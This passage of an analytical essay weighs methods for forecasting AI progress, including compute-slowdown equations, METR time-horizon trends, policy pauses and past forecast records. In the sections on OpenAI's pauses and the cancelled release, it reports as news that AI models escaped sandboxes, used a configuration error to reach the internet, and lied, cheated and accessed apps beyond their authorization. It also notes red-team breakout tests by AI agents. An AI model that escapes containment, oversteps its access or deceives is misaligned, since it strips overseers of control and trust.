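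To find the cause, Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research. The acceleration therefore did not meet the test, regardless of its size. Curves can't show what caused a change, so interviews are a reasonable way to look for the cause, but they rely on a company's staff to judge how much AI helped them, and outsiders can't repeat them.

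METR found in November that AI probably caused most of Anthropic's acceleration since October 2025, which is relevant to both parts of the test. But the interval for the speed-up starts at 1.5 times, so even this estimate doesn't settle whether the pace has doubled.

Epoch AI's public scores suggest that one company can speed up without the whole field doing so. Anthropic's scores rose by about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by about 22 a year up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Yet the record score across all companies kept to its trend of 14 points a year. Anthropic began the faster period 3 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5 and ended it in the lead, so part of its acceleration came from catching up. A forecaster who applied Anthropic's faster pace to the whole field would be assuming that the leaders had sped up too, which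 their scores up to September don't show.

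## What happens when policy or supply limits slow a driver?

A change in the pace of progress takes months to show up in benchmark scores, but some causes are public long before that, such as a government restricting chip exports, a grid operator ceasing to connect data centres, or a company pausing training. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a small driver model that forecasters can use to predict the effects of such events. In this model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

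### From compute to the time horizon

In the first of their two equations, the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. The second equation describes how research improves algorithms:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and E is the compute that a developer uses for experiments. The parameter λ sets how much it helps to run more experiments, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. The equation leaves out the number of researchers because Whitfill and colleagues assume that a shortage of compute, rather than of people, limits research.

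Dividing both sides by A shows that algorithmic efficiency grows at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate is steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which requires

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Growth here is logarithmic, as in the accounting identity. If algorithms improve more slowly than this, experiments grow faster than difficulty does, and progress speeds up until the two balance. The gap halves within months at recent rates of compute growth.

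A chip shortage therefore slows training and algorithms together. If training and experiments keep fixed shares of a developer's research compute, they grow at the same rate, and the equations combine into

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

γ is the percentage gain in the time horizon from 1% more effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and use a λ/β of about 0.95 for OpenAI. With these values, if compute doubles twice a year, algorithmic efficiency grows 3.7x a year and the horizon doubles every 6.8 months, close to METR's long-run trend. If compute doubles only once a year, efficiency grows 1.9x and the horizon takes 13.6 months to double.

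### A test on two families of models

The result holds for future models only if γ stays constant as training runs grow. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ was constant in the past because the time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates. They also tested this on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which has several sizes trained in nearly the same way. If γ is constant, the logarithm of the horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, at the same slope in both families. They estimated Qwen's horizons from benchmark scores and measured Llama's on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

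They gave each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level and fitted one slope to all 30 data points. That slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906). The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which was too little for the largest. They then replaced each model's compute with the smaller amount that would have reached the same loss with the best balance of parameters and text. This raised the R² to 0.949.

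The relationship held over about four orders of magnitude of compute, which is encouraging, but a line that bends slightly downwards fitted even better (0.972). The test also covers only two families, and because it holds algorithms fixed, it provides no evidence for the second equation, which accounts for about half of the predicted slowdown.

### Seven years late

To make a forecast, Whitfill and colleagues needed only the ratio of past growth rates:

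future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

They estimated OpenAI's past research compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. To project future compute, they used OpenAI's spending plan to 2030, as the press reported it in September 2025, and assumed that the amount of compute each dollar buys would keep growing at its past rate. Under this plan, compute stays close to its trend until about 2028, and then its growth slows. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it would arrive seven years later than the trend implies.

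The 80% milestone suffers a longer delay because AI reaches it later, so more of the remaining progress happens during the slow period. Suppose growth falls to a fraction r of its old rate. If the old trend would have reached a milestone T years after the slowdown began, then

delay = T × (1/r − 1)

The published delays roughly fit an r of one third. At that value, progress that would have taken one year at the old pace takes three after the slowdown starts, a delay of two years. Diminishing returns lengthen the delays. With the bent line, a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

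The forecast depends heavily on OpenAI's spending plan because it is so sensitive to when the slowdown starts. Later reports gave a higher figure for that planned spending. If the extra money postpones the slowdown by one year, the delay shrinks by two years. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project also wrote in August 2026 that he expected more spending on data centres than he had in December.

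The assumption that past growth was steady also looks weaker now, because Epoch AI found that progress accelerated in 2024. Unless research compute accelerated by as much, each unit of compute growth began to bring more progress than before. A forecaster who uses the higher recent ratio gets earlier dates for every milestone. Halving compute growth would still halve horizon growth, so the equation could be useful even if the published dates are wrong.

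Leaving out labour is more serious, because AI could add labour much faster than hiring does. Whitfill and colleagues show that adding human researchers changes little. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6x a year, halving the growth of compute would slow the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. With the same parameters, if compute growth fell from 4x to 2x a year, the effective research staff would have to grow 6.7x a year, instead of 1.6x, to make up the difference.

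Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model stops working once AI labour can drive progress without more compute. METR's November finding that AI probably caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic suggests that this is no longer far-fetched. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public model that OpenAI rates "high" for its ability to speed up AI development. That rating is a judgement about risk, so it doesn't provide a growth rate for the equation.

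Becker has since said that it is perhaps too aggressive to assume all algorithmic progress depends on compute. If half of that progress would continue regardless, halving compute growth in the example above would slow the horizon's growth by 38% rather than 50%.

Developers can also reduce the effect of a shortage by moving compute between uses. In one version of their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues assume that only a tenth of research compute goes to training. A company whose research compute stopped growing could then double its training compute by cutting compute for experiments by just 11%. By their equation, this would eventually bring more than 40% of the progress expected from doubling all research compute, although a company can't repeat the shift many times.

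Recent results support Becker's later view that remarkable milestones may arrive before a slowdown has much effect. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, 3.8 doublings short of a working month. At METR's long-run pace, horizons would reach a working month in early 2028, about when the projected slowdown starts. If they doubled every four months, they would reach it in May 2027. At the long-run pace, a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would come about 16 months after the early 2028 date, so a slowdown in 2028 could still delay it considerably.

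### A halt compared with a slower pace

A driver model can represent a policy or supply limit as slower growth in an input or as a delay. Chip export controls and limits on electricity normally slow the growth of compute, at least for the developers they affect, while a training pause is a delay. The table compares the two effects over three years, starting from the current pace of 15 ECI points a year that Lifland and colleagues use.

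| Gain in ECI points after | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interruption | 7.5 | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Six-month halt, then the old pace | 0 | 7.5 | 22.5 | 37.5 |
| Pace halved permanently | 3.8 | 7.5 | 15 | 22.5 |

The halt sets AI back more at first, but after a year the slower pace has set it back just as much. From then on, AI falls another 7.5 points behind every year at the slower pace. It would gain 30 points in two years without an interruption, in two and a half with the halt, and in four at half the pace. Someone who compared only the scores at the start and end of the first year couldn't tell a halt from a slower pace, but they could usually tell from the cause.

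A six-month halt in training may delay AI progress by less than six months. If chips keep arriving during the halt, the developer's compute returns to its old path as soon as training resumes. In Whitfill and colleagues' equations, algorithms catch up as well, because the missing experiments become a shrinking share of all the experiments ever run. If the halt also stops companies from building data centres, compute falls six months behind its old path and stays there.

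Catching up takes time, because a developer has to train a new AI model before it can benefit from better algorithms or more chips. Whitfill and colleagues leave out this delay for simplicity. The AI Futures Project recently added it by simulating the leading company's training run. The project can now estimate the effect of policies that reduce the compute available for AI development, and its forecasting model predicts a somewhat slower rise to superintelligence than before.

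### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the first pause in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI moved resources to safety and gave the pause's length as two weeks. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (The Tribune) quotes the company as saying that reinforcement learning and internal use of the models restarted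 11 days after the pause began.

At 15 points a year, two weeks of progress equals 0.6 ECI points and 11 days equals 0.5. Even if OpenAI permanently lost all of that progress, the total of about one point would be smaller than the usual scatter of record scores around their trend, so a series model can leave out pauses this short.

Lasting restrictions could matter more than the two pauses. OpenAI resumed training with internet access cut off, and Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that the company has added safety requirements that could slow future releases. If such rules slowed progress by 5%, they would reduce gains by 0.75 points a year, and after about 16 months the total loss would exceed that from the two pauses. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining of a recent model to strengthen its security.

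### When a finished model stays inside the company

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled it in late September. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, 75 days after it began rolling out GPT-6 Astra.

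The ECI and the time horizon date each model by its public release, so a withheld model leaves a gap in the series. Suppose a developer improves its AI by 15 points a year, normally releases often, and then holds everything back for six months. The public record stays flat, then jumps by 7.5 points when the next model comes out. Until that release, the series looks the same as if research had stopped. The release then returns the series to its earlier trend, whereas a six-month halt in research would leave it 7.5 points below that trend if the developer never caught up.

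Ordinary gaps between releases produce the same pattern on a smaller scale. Epoch AI's record score didn't change between Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, then rose about 4.5 points in a day. The trend would have added 3.3 points over those 86 days. The gap isn't good evidence that anyone was withholding a stronger model, because o1's record had earlier stood for 104 days.

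The next release may not show the full jump either, because it may not be the model the company held back. InfoCity reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2% on the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, at less than a third of the cost. Much of that improvement was in price, which a capability series doesn't measure.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who spoke to Axios. Business Today's account of that report describes the unreleased models at both companies as far more capable than the public ones. The claim comes from people familiar with internal discussions and is hard to check from outside. If it is right, the effect on the public trend depends on whether the gap is growing. A constant delay between finishing a model and releasing it lowers the whole line without changing its slope. But if the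 delay grows from two months to five over a year, the public record covers only nine months of progress in that year and rises by 11.3 points instead of 15. A forecaster would see progress slow by a quarter even though progress inside the companies had not slowed. If the delay then shrank, progress would appear to speed up.

A driver model has the same problem if its builder fits it to public scores and release dates. Release dates suit a forecast of what customers will be able to use, but for a forecast of AI-driven research, the date when a company starts using an AI model internally matters more, because the model can help with research before its release.

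Halstead suggests that AI's honesty and reliability could become a separate bottleneck. Coding uplift might then grow more slowly, because companies couldn't trust AI with the work even if it had the technical skill. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra fits this idea, although OpenAI had a replacement ready within two months.

### The Texas grid pause

Texas limited electricity rather than training. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres waiting to connect to the grid. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, immediately paused both its first group study of large power users and approvals to switch on data centres of 75 megawatts or more. Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026) describes a second order, on 21 September, that stopped state agencies from issuing the permits data centres need.

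Only the halt on permits has clearly ended. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that the environmental regulator was issuing permits again by 16 November, but that by 28 November there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted the grid pause. ERCOT's reports on the audit are due by 10 December, and the state's utility commissioners plan to discuss them on 17 December. A company with a permit can build a data centre but still needs approval to draw power from the grid.

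The size of Texas's interconnection queue is a poor guide to how much compute the pause affects. *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026) reports that the queue is more than five times the state's record demand for electricity. Many of those projects were never likely to be built. When ERCOT sorted them in September, it put only 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier and excluded 302 gigawatts from the study. Counting the whole queue as future supply would give a figure about seven times the size of the top tier.

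A forecaster needs to know what share of AI developers' planned new compute was in Texas. If developers expected their compute to grow fourfold in a year, but the fifth of the additions planned for Texas could not open, compute would grow 3.4x instead. By Whitfill and colleagues' equation, the time horizon would then grow about 12% more slowly that year. The effect would be smaller if companies moved the chips to other states or generated their own power. If the Texas sites opened a year late, compute could return to its old path, so the pause would act as a delay. A permanent limit on new connections would lower the growth rate.

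### Giving a slowdown a probability

Nobody knows yet which of these Texas will get. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that the incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, promised an immediate moratorium on data centres until lawmakers agree on stricter rules. She takes office in January. A forecaster can treat the moratorium as a scenario, estimate its probability, run the driver model with and without it, and average the results:

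P(milestone by a date) = sum over scenarios of P(scenario) × P(milestone by that date in the scenario)

The AI Futures Project forecasts progress at the fastest feasible pace, which it considers more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are. This makes the forecasts easier to compare with each other, but anyone who wants to predict when a milestone will arrive still has to account for the chance of a slowdown.

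Suppose AI would reach some milestone by 2028 in half of all simulated futures if nobody intervened, and a slowdown would prevent this in four out of five of those futures. If every future has a 30% chance of a slowdown, the chance of reaching the milestone by 2028 falls from 50% to 38%.

But slowdowns are probably more likely when AI is advancing quickly. For example, OpenAI paused training because its most capable models had got out of their test environments. Suppose the chance of a slowdown is 50% in the fast futures and 10% in the others. The average chance of a slowdown is still 30%, but the chance of reaching the milestone by 2028 falls further, to 30%.

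## Which kind of model has forecast better?

A probability like that is only as reliable as the model that produced it, but nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of model fairly. A fair comparison would give a series model and a driver model the same data up to some past date, then score their forecasts of the same later result. One obstacle is that series models usually forecast scores, which researchers can often check within months, while driver models usually forecast milestones such as an automated coder, which may be years away. Ge and colleagues call it critical to assess which models have forecast progress more accurately as new data arrive, but that work has barely begun.

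*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison. It backtests six ways of predicting benchmark scores on 38 language models, some starting from training compute and others from release date. The paper's own forecast uses a release-date method, in which the date predicts how highly people rate a model when they compare chatbots' answers, and that rating predicts the benchmark score. We can learn little from this about driver models in general, because compute alone leaves out better algorithms.

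The only other evidence is a scattered record of separate forecasts. In the table, "judgement" means people gave their own estimates without a formal model.

| Kind | Made | Target | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | August 2021 | Best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Judgement | February 2022 | Chance of an AI gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Under 8% (Christiano), over 16% (Yudkowsky) | It happened |
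| Driver | 2023 | AI able to do almost anything people can | 2040 | Open, but newer inputs give about 2030 |
| Series (hindcast) | September 2024 | Capability of the best models over the next year | Old trend continues | Higher than forecast |
| Series | February 2025 | Best score on SWE-bench Verified at the start of 2026 | 87% | About 81% |
| Series | March 2025 | Time horizon in February 2026 | 190 or 430 minutes | About 720 minutes |
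| Driver and judgement | April 2025 | Pace of progress in *AI 2027* | As in the scenario | About 65% of it, later 75% |
| Series | April 2026 | Time horizon without written reasoning, in 2028 | 7 minutes | Probably 15 to 40 minutes by September 2026 |
| Driver | August 2026 | Chance that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast by November | Under 4% | METR's estimate implies about 1.7 times |

Progress was faster than seven of the nine forecasts predicted. Counting how often each kind of model forecast better would be meaningless, because the targets differ so much in difficulty and in how far ahead they were. The list isn't a fair sample either, since people are more likely to write about a forecast that went badly wrong.

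### Extending the trend

Ho and colleagues ran their hindcast on the capability scores behind the ECI. They fitted a line to the leading models up to the start of September 2024 and compared it with the following year's results. They describe the forecast as slightly too low. They chose the date as a worst case, just before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Every later record-setting model was a reasoning model.

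A small error on this scale can mean a large error in time horizon. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 in June 2024. If progress had continued at 0.352 units a year, the pace Ho and colleagues found for the period before April 2024, the best model in August 2025 would have scored about 2.21. GPT-5 scored 2.65. Their formula converts 2.21 to a time horizon of about 36 minutes and 2.65 to about three hours.

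METR's trend was public before the outcome, so it can be tested as a forecast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in late February 2025 with a time horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 came out just over 11 months later. The horizon should have grown to about 190 minutes in that time at the time-horizon paper's long-run pace, a doubling every 207 days. Even the fast end of the paper's interval, a doubling every 166 days, gives only about 255 minutes. The faster pace of 2024 and 2025, a doubling every four months, gives about 430 minutes.

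Opus 4.6 reached about 720 minutes. Extending the long-run trend gives a date of March 2027 for that level, which is 13 months too late, while the faster trend gives May 2026, three months too late. The series model was therefore fairly good with the short window but poor with the long one. In March 2025 the long window looked like the more cautious choice, because the short one contained so few models.

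METR's changes to its tasks and methods account for some of the miss. The original trend came from the old tasks, while the 720-minute figure comes from the expanded suite. METR found that the expansion raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, but its estimate for Opus 4.5 by only 11%. METR says its tracker has original-suite figures only for models up to November 2025, so Opus 4.6 has no like-for-like result. If the new tasks raised Opus 4.6's estimate by 55% too, the old tasks would have given about 465 minutes, which is still well over twice the slow forecast but close to the fast one.

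The time horizon of Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. Aigazine reported that METR's first estimate was 14.5 hours, with an interval from six to nearly 98 hours. The statistical correction in March lowered the estimate to about 12 hours. But even six hours, the low end of the first interval, would have been above the entire range forecast from the long-run trend.

Other known problems with the measure explain less of the miss. Nguyen and Fithian found a stretch of easier gains, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past it. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%, but most of that increase would cancel out because the forecast starts from one horizon and is scored on another.

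The single S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's series failed as soon as Opus 4.6 came out, and a more recent forecast from a different series also failed within months. That series comes from Think Fast, a test suite that measures the time horizon of AI models answering without written reasoning, or chain of thought ("no-CoT"). The median forecast, based on models from 2019 to April 2026, was 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the tasks, but even the low end of the wider range, 8 minutes, is above the 2028 forecast. Astra improved most on tasks that require many sequential steps of reasoning, such as puzzles.

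The forecast by Pimpale and colleagues was too high for the best coding agents and too low for simple ones. They expected the best agents to solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified at the start of 2026, and ordinary models in a simple agent to solve 54%. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and the same model solved about 74% on the benchmark's leaderboard for a minimal agent. The gap was about seven percentage points instead of the expected 33, because models had come to rely much less on the software around them. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it ignored the recent practice of giving models more computing power when they answer.

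### Starting from the causes

Driver models can have sound equations and still give wrong forecasts because their inputs are wrong. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model gave a date of 2040 in 2023, but training compute and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson had assumed. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that the central estimate is around 2030 with updated trends. Language models drafted most of the review, and RAND's researchers directed, checked and revised it.

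The ten-year shift is partly a failure of extrapolation, because Davidson needed trends to project the model's inputs. But a forecaster can check those inputs every year and correct the date long before 2040, whereas someone with only a date for AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most work) would have to wait to see whether it arrives on time. Correcting the inputs doesn't test the rest of the model, which could have the right figures for available compute and still be badly wrong about how much compute human-level AI needs.

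*AI 2027* is easier to score because it describes measurable progress month by month. The AI Futures Project compared its predictions with events and found that progress on the quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted. A later grading raised the figure to about 75%. The scenario has a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027, 23 months after publication. If the slower pace held throughout, that date would move to about March 2028 at 65% or about November 2027 at 75%.

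This is a good result for a forecast that many people considered wild, although the group graded its own work. It's hard to credit the result to a driver model in particular, because the scenario combined a METR-style trend, a simulation and a lot of judgement. The forecasters also later found mistakes in the simulation.

AI may have moved faster than the *AI 2027* scenario on one important measure. METR found that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace, which the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers several months ahead of the scenario. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself.) This finding differs from the grading partly because METR's estimate includes Anthropic's unreleased models, while much of the grading relies on public results, which lag behind.

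The acceleration surprised others besides the AI Futures Project. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi. The Indian Express reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. A driver model based only on training compute would therefore not have predicted the acceleration either. A model with feedback from AI research included the right mechanism, though its forecasters expected it to act more slowly.

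Whether a forecast looks too fast also depends on what it is predicting. METR's trend was too slow for METR's own tasks, but both that trend and *AI 2027* were too fast for the research tasks inside OpenAI that Naam looked at. Naam still writes that the forecasters have "in many cases" been "stunningly accurate". Four months of data from one company can't settle the question, but a forecaster who wants to predict useful work shouldn't rely on METR's tasks to test a forecast.

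*METR Time Horizons* made a driver-based prediction that the growth of time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's old tasks are too easy to test this, and Anthropic's index shows no slowdown so far, but one could still occur before the end of 2027.

### Forecasts made by judgement

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on several AI benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, on which the best model at the time scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Steinhardt thought the 2025 forecast was surprisingly high. Google's Minerva model reached 50.3% in June 2022, close to the score forecast for three years later.

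Minerva combined several things that a driver model might have included. Google started with a very large language model, trained it further on mathematical and scientific text, and took its most common answer from many attempts. Even with one attempt, it scored 33.6%, far above the forecast. The forecasters did better on other benchmarks. They predicted 57.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where the result was 67.5%. On a test of whether image classifiers resist deliberate tampering, they were too optimistic, predicting 70.4% when the best result was 66.6%.

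Yudkowsky, who expects jumps, and Christiano, who expects more gradual progress, disagreed about how likely it was that an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put the chance at under 8% and recorded Yudkowsky's estimate as over 16%. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores, and a comment on the post reports that Christiano confirmed the result.

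Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice the probability that Christiano had, so Christiano credited him with one bit of evidence, which doubles the odds in his favour. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% for that outcome was only slightly higher than Yudkowsky's 84%. One bit is weak evidence, so someone who initially thought Christiano three times as likely as Yudkowsky to have the better view of AI would still favour Christiano by 3 to 2.

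Christiano also wrote beforehand that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a very fast takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. But he didn't think it would be much evidence about extrapolating trends, since there was almost no trend to extrapolate, or about smooth progress in crowded fields, since few people had invested in automated theorem proving. A large effort on a neglected problem can produce a jump even if Christiano is right that progress in crowded fields is smooth. He had also given AI less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem. Under his rule, the hardest problem in 2025 was problem 6, which neither company's system solved.

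Larger groups did no better. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar question in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, gave a 2.3% chance of an AI gold by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6%. The superforecasters' median date for the first gold was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. Results on the tournament's short-term AI questions provide a little evidence for giving the experts more weight, although both groups underestimated progress. Sarma and colleagues, however, say there is no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each kind of expertise. The institute now surveys a separate panel of experts repeatedly, which should eventually produce a longer record.

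### Tasks that AI can't do yet

The worst misses on MATH and the Olympiad were on tasks that AI could barely do when people made their forecasts. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) argues that extrapolation should fail on such tasks. Once AI has some minimal competence at a task, past progress is often the more reliable guide to how quickly it will improve. A task that AI can't do at all has no useful trend, and Erdil thinks forecasters should instead reason from how hard the task is and what resources it requires.

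He gives several examples of people who assumed that future AI would be a better version of present AI. In 2013 the economists Frey and Osborne expected computers to take over tasks for which programmers could write explicit rules. Deep learning then produced systems that do many tasks without anyone writing, or even understanding, the rules. Later, other economists described AI as "prediction machines", which fitted the systems of that period but not the newer ones that write essays and software. The computer scientist Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do doesn't mention programming, mathematics, image generation or answering questions.

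Erdil makes the same objection to a 2024 forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, language models could affect about 20% of tasks, and automation would be worthwhile for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. Labour makes up half the cost of these tasks, so a 30% saving on labour cuts their total cost by 15%. That raises productivity on them by about 17.6%, which is about 0.8% when averaged over all tasks. Erdil considers this reasonable for slightly better language models, but objects that the 20% leaves out everything that AI will learn to do in the next decade.

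Erdil's alternative starts from the human brain as proof that a machine with certain resources can do any task people can. He estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Over a billion seconds, or roughly 30 years, that comes to 10²⁴ operations of training, which the largest AI training runs had already passed. AI lacks an algorithm as good as the brain's. The brain's algorithm came from evolution, and Erdil puts an upper limit of 10⁴⁵ operations on the search for it.

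He then guesses that AI developers have used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations in total on their own search, and that this total will grow about a thousandfold by 2030. If the right algorithm is equally likely to turn up at any order of magnitude between today's total and 10⁴⁵, a thousandfold increase covers three of the remaining 15 to 19 orders. The chance of finding it is then 16 to 20%. Erdil halves this to allow for mistakes in the model, which gives 10% for human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the true figure is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

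The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that every order of magnitude is equally likely. Erdil describes 10⁴⁵ as a loose upper limit. If the search never needs more than 10³⁵ operations, the same three orders of magnitude give a chance of 33 to 60%. The calculation is also about human-level AI in general, so nobody could have used it to predict when AI would win at the Olympiad.

Forecasts of this type have a mixed record too. In 1999 Ray Kurzweil combined an estimate of the brain's computing power with the trend in computer chips and predicted human-level AI in 2029. That prediction looks much less strange now than it did then. But Hans Moravec used similar reasoning in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010, and later moved his date to 2040.

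Erdil's examples also count more against one kind of extrapolation than another. Frey and Osborne made an assumption about what kind of thing AI would be instead of extending a measured series. METR's trend avoids some of this problem by putting tasks on a scale of length, so that an AI's results on one-hour tasks help forecast results on ten-hour tasks that it still mostly fails. The trend doesn't help with kinds of tasks that the suite leaves out. The leap in scores on ARC-AGI-3 is a good recent example of Erdil's point, since a straight line through the first scores would have put success decades away.

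### Evidence from other fields

Energy researchers have run a more direct test, though between formal models and experts. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares experts' past forecasts for six technologies, including solar and wind power, with the actual costs in 2019. It also calculates what simple models would have forecast from the data available at the time. Some of these models extended the cost trend through time, and others related cost to how much of the technology people had installed.

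The models did better than the experts overall. Their ranges contained the actual costs much more often, and their median forecasts were closer. Almost all the expert and model forecasts underestimated progress, which Meng and colleagues attribute to changes across the energy sector, including government policies. The study supports using a formal model instead of unaided judgement, but it is weaker evidence about which kind of model to use. The models based on installation most resemble driver models, and in the earlier work on experience curves, such models forecast about as well as time trends.

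A driver model also splits one hard question into several smaller ones, which psychologists call decomposition. In *Judgmental decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) had 280 people make 1,078 estimates for ten problems, some directly and some by estimating parts and multiplying them. Splitting the problem improved accuracy when the answer was an extreme number that people were very uncertain about. Otherwise, it often made the estimates worse.

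The arithmetic explains why. If each of three parts is typically wrong by a factor of 2, and the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 3.3. With ten such parts it is wrong by a factor of about 9. In general, with n parts that are each wrong by a factor k,

typical error of the product = k^√n

Splitting the question therefore helps only if people know the parts much better than they know the whole. For AI, this favours a driver model based mainly on compute, because researchers can measure the growth of compute fairly well. It counts against adding parts that nobody can measure, such as how quickly an AI's research taste will improve beyond that of any human. The date of human-level AI is extremely uncertain, so even a rough driver model may beat a direct guess. Next year's ECI score is less uncertain, so the direct trend is hard to beat for that forecast.

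Forecasters don't have to choose just one method. Armstrong (2001), in *Combining Forecasts*, reviewed 30 comparisons in which researchers had averaged several forecasts with equal weights. Averaging reduced the error by about 12.5% on average, compared with the typical single forecast, and Armstrong found that it works best when the methods differ substantially and use different information. If two forecasts have the same typical error s, and their errors have a correlation of ρ,

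typical error of the average = s × √((1 + ρ) / 2)

Averaging two equally accurate forecasts cuts the typical error by 29% if their errors are independent, but by only 5% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Many driver models of AI start from METR's trend, so averaging them with a trend line will often add little information.

Averaging two forecasts helps most when one is too high and the other too low. METR's long-run trend was too slow and *AI 2027* was too fast, so a forecaster who weighed both in 2025 would probably have done better than one who relied on only one of them. When both forecasts miss in the same direction, as METR's long-run and short-run trends did for Opus 4.6, the average is more accurate than the worse forecast but less accurate than the better one.

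### The forecasts that matter most

Sarma and colleagues point out that no forecast of when AGI will arrive has ever come true, so nobody has a track record on the question most of these methods are meant to answer. Some early predicted dates, including Moravec's, have passed without AGI. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 older predictions and found that those from experts were no different from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed.

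Without outcomes to check forecasts against, the main clue is how the forecasts have changed. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2060. In a similar survey a year later, it was 2047. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. People who use evidence well should be about as likely to move a date later as earlier, so a long run of changes in one direction suggests forecasters had been reacting too slowly to evidence. But changing the definition affects the date even more than these revisions did. In the 2023 survey, the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116.

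Sarma and colleagues rate compute trends and the general shift towards earlier dates as robust signals, and specific dates as weak ones. The ratings reflect how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurate they have been. The review also criticises influential models because they haven't been independently tested. The *AI 2027* model is a partial exception. Objections from titotal helped its builders find mistakes, which suggests that more such testing would be worthwhile.

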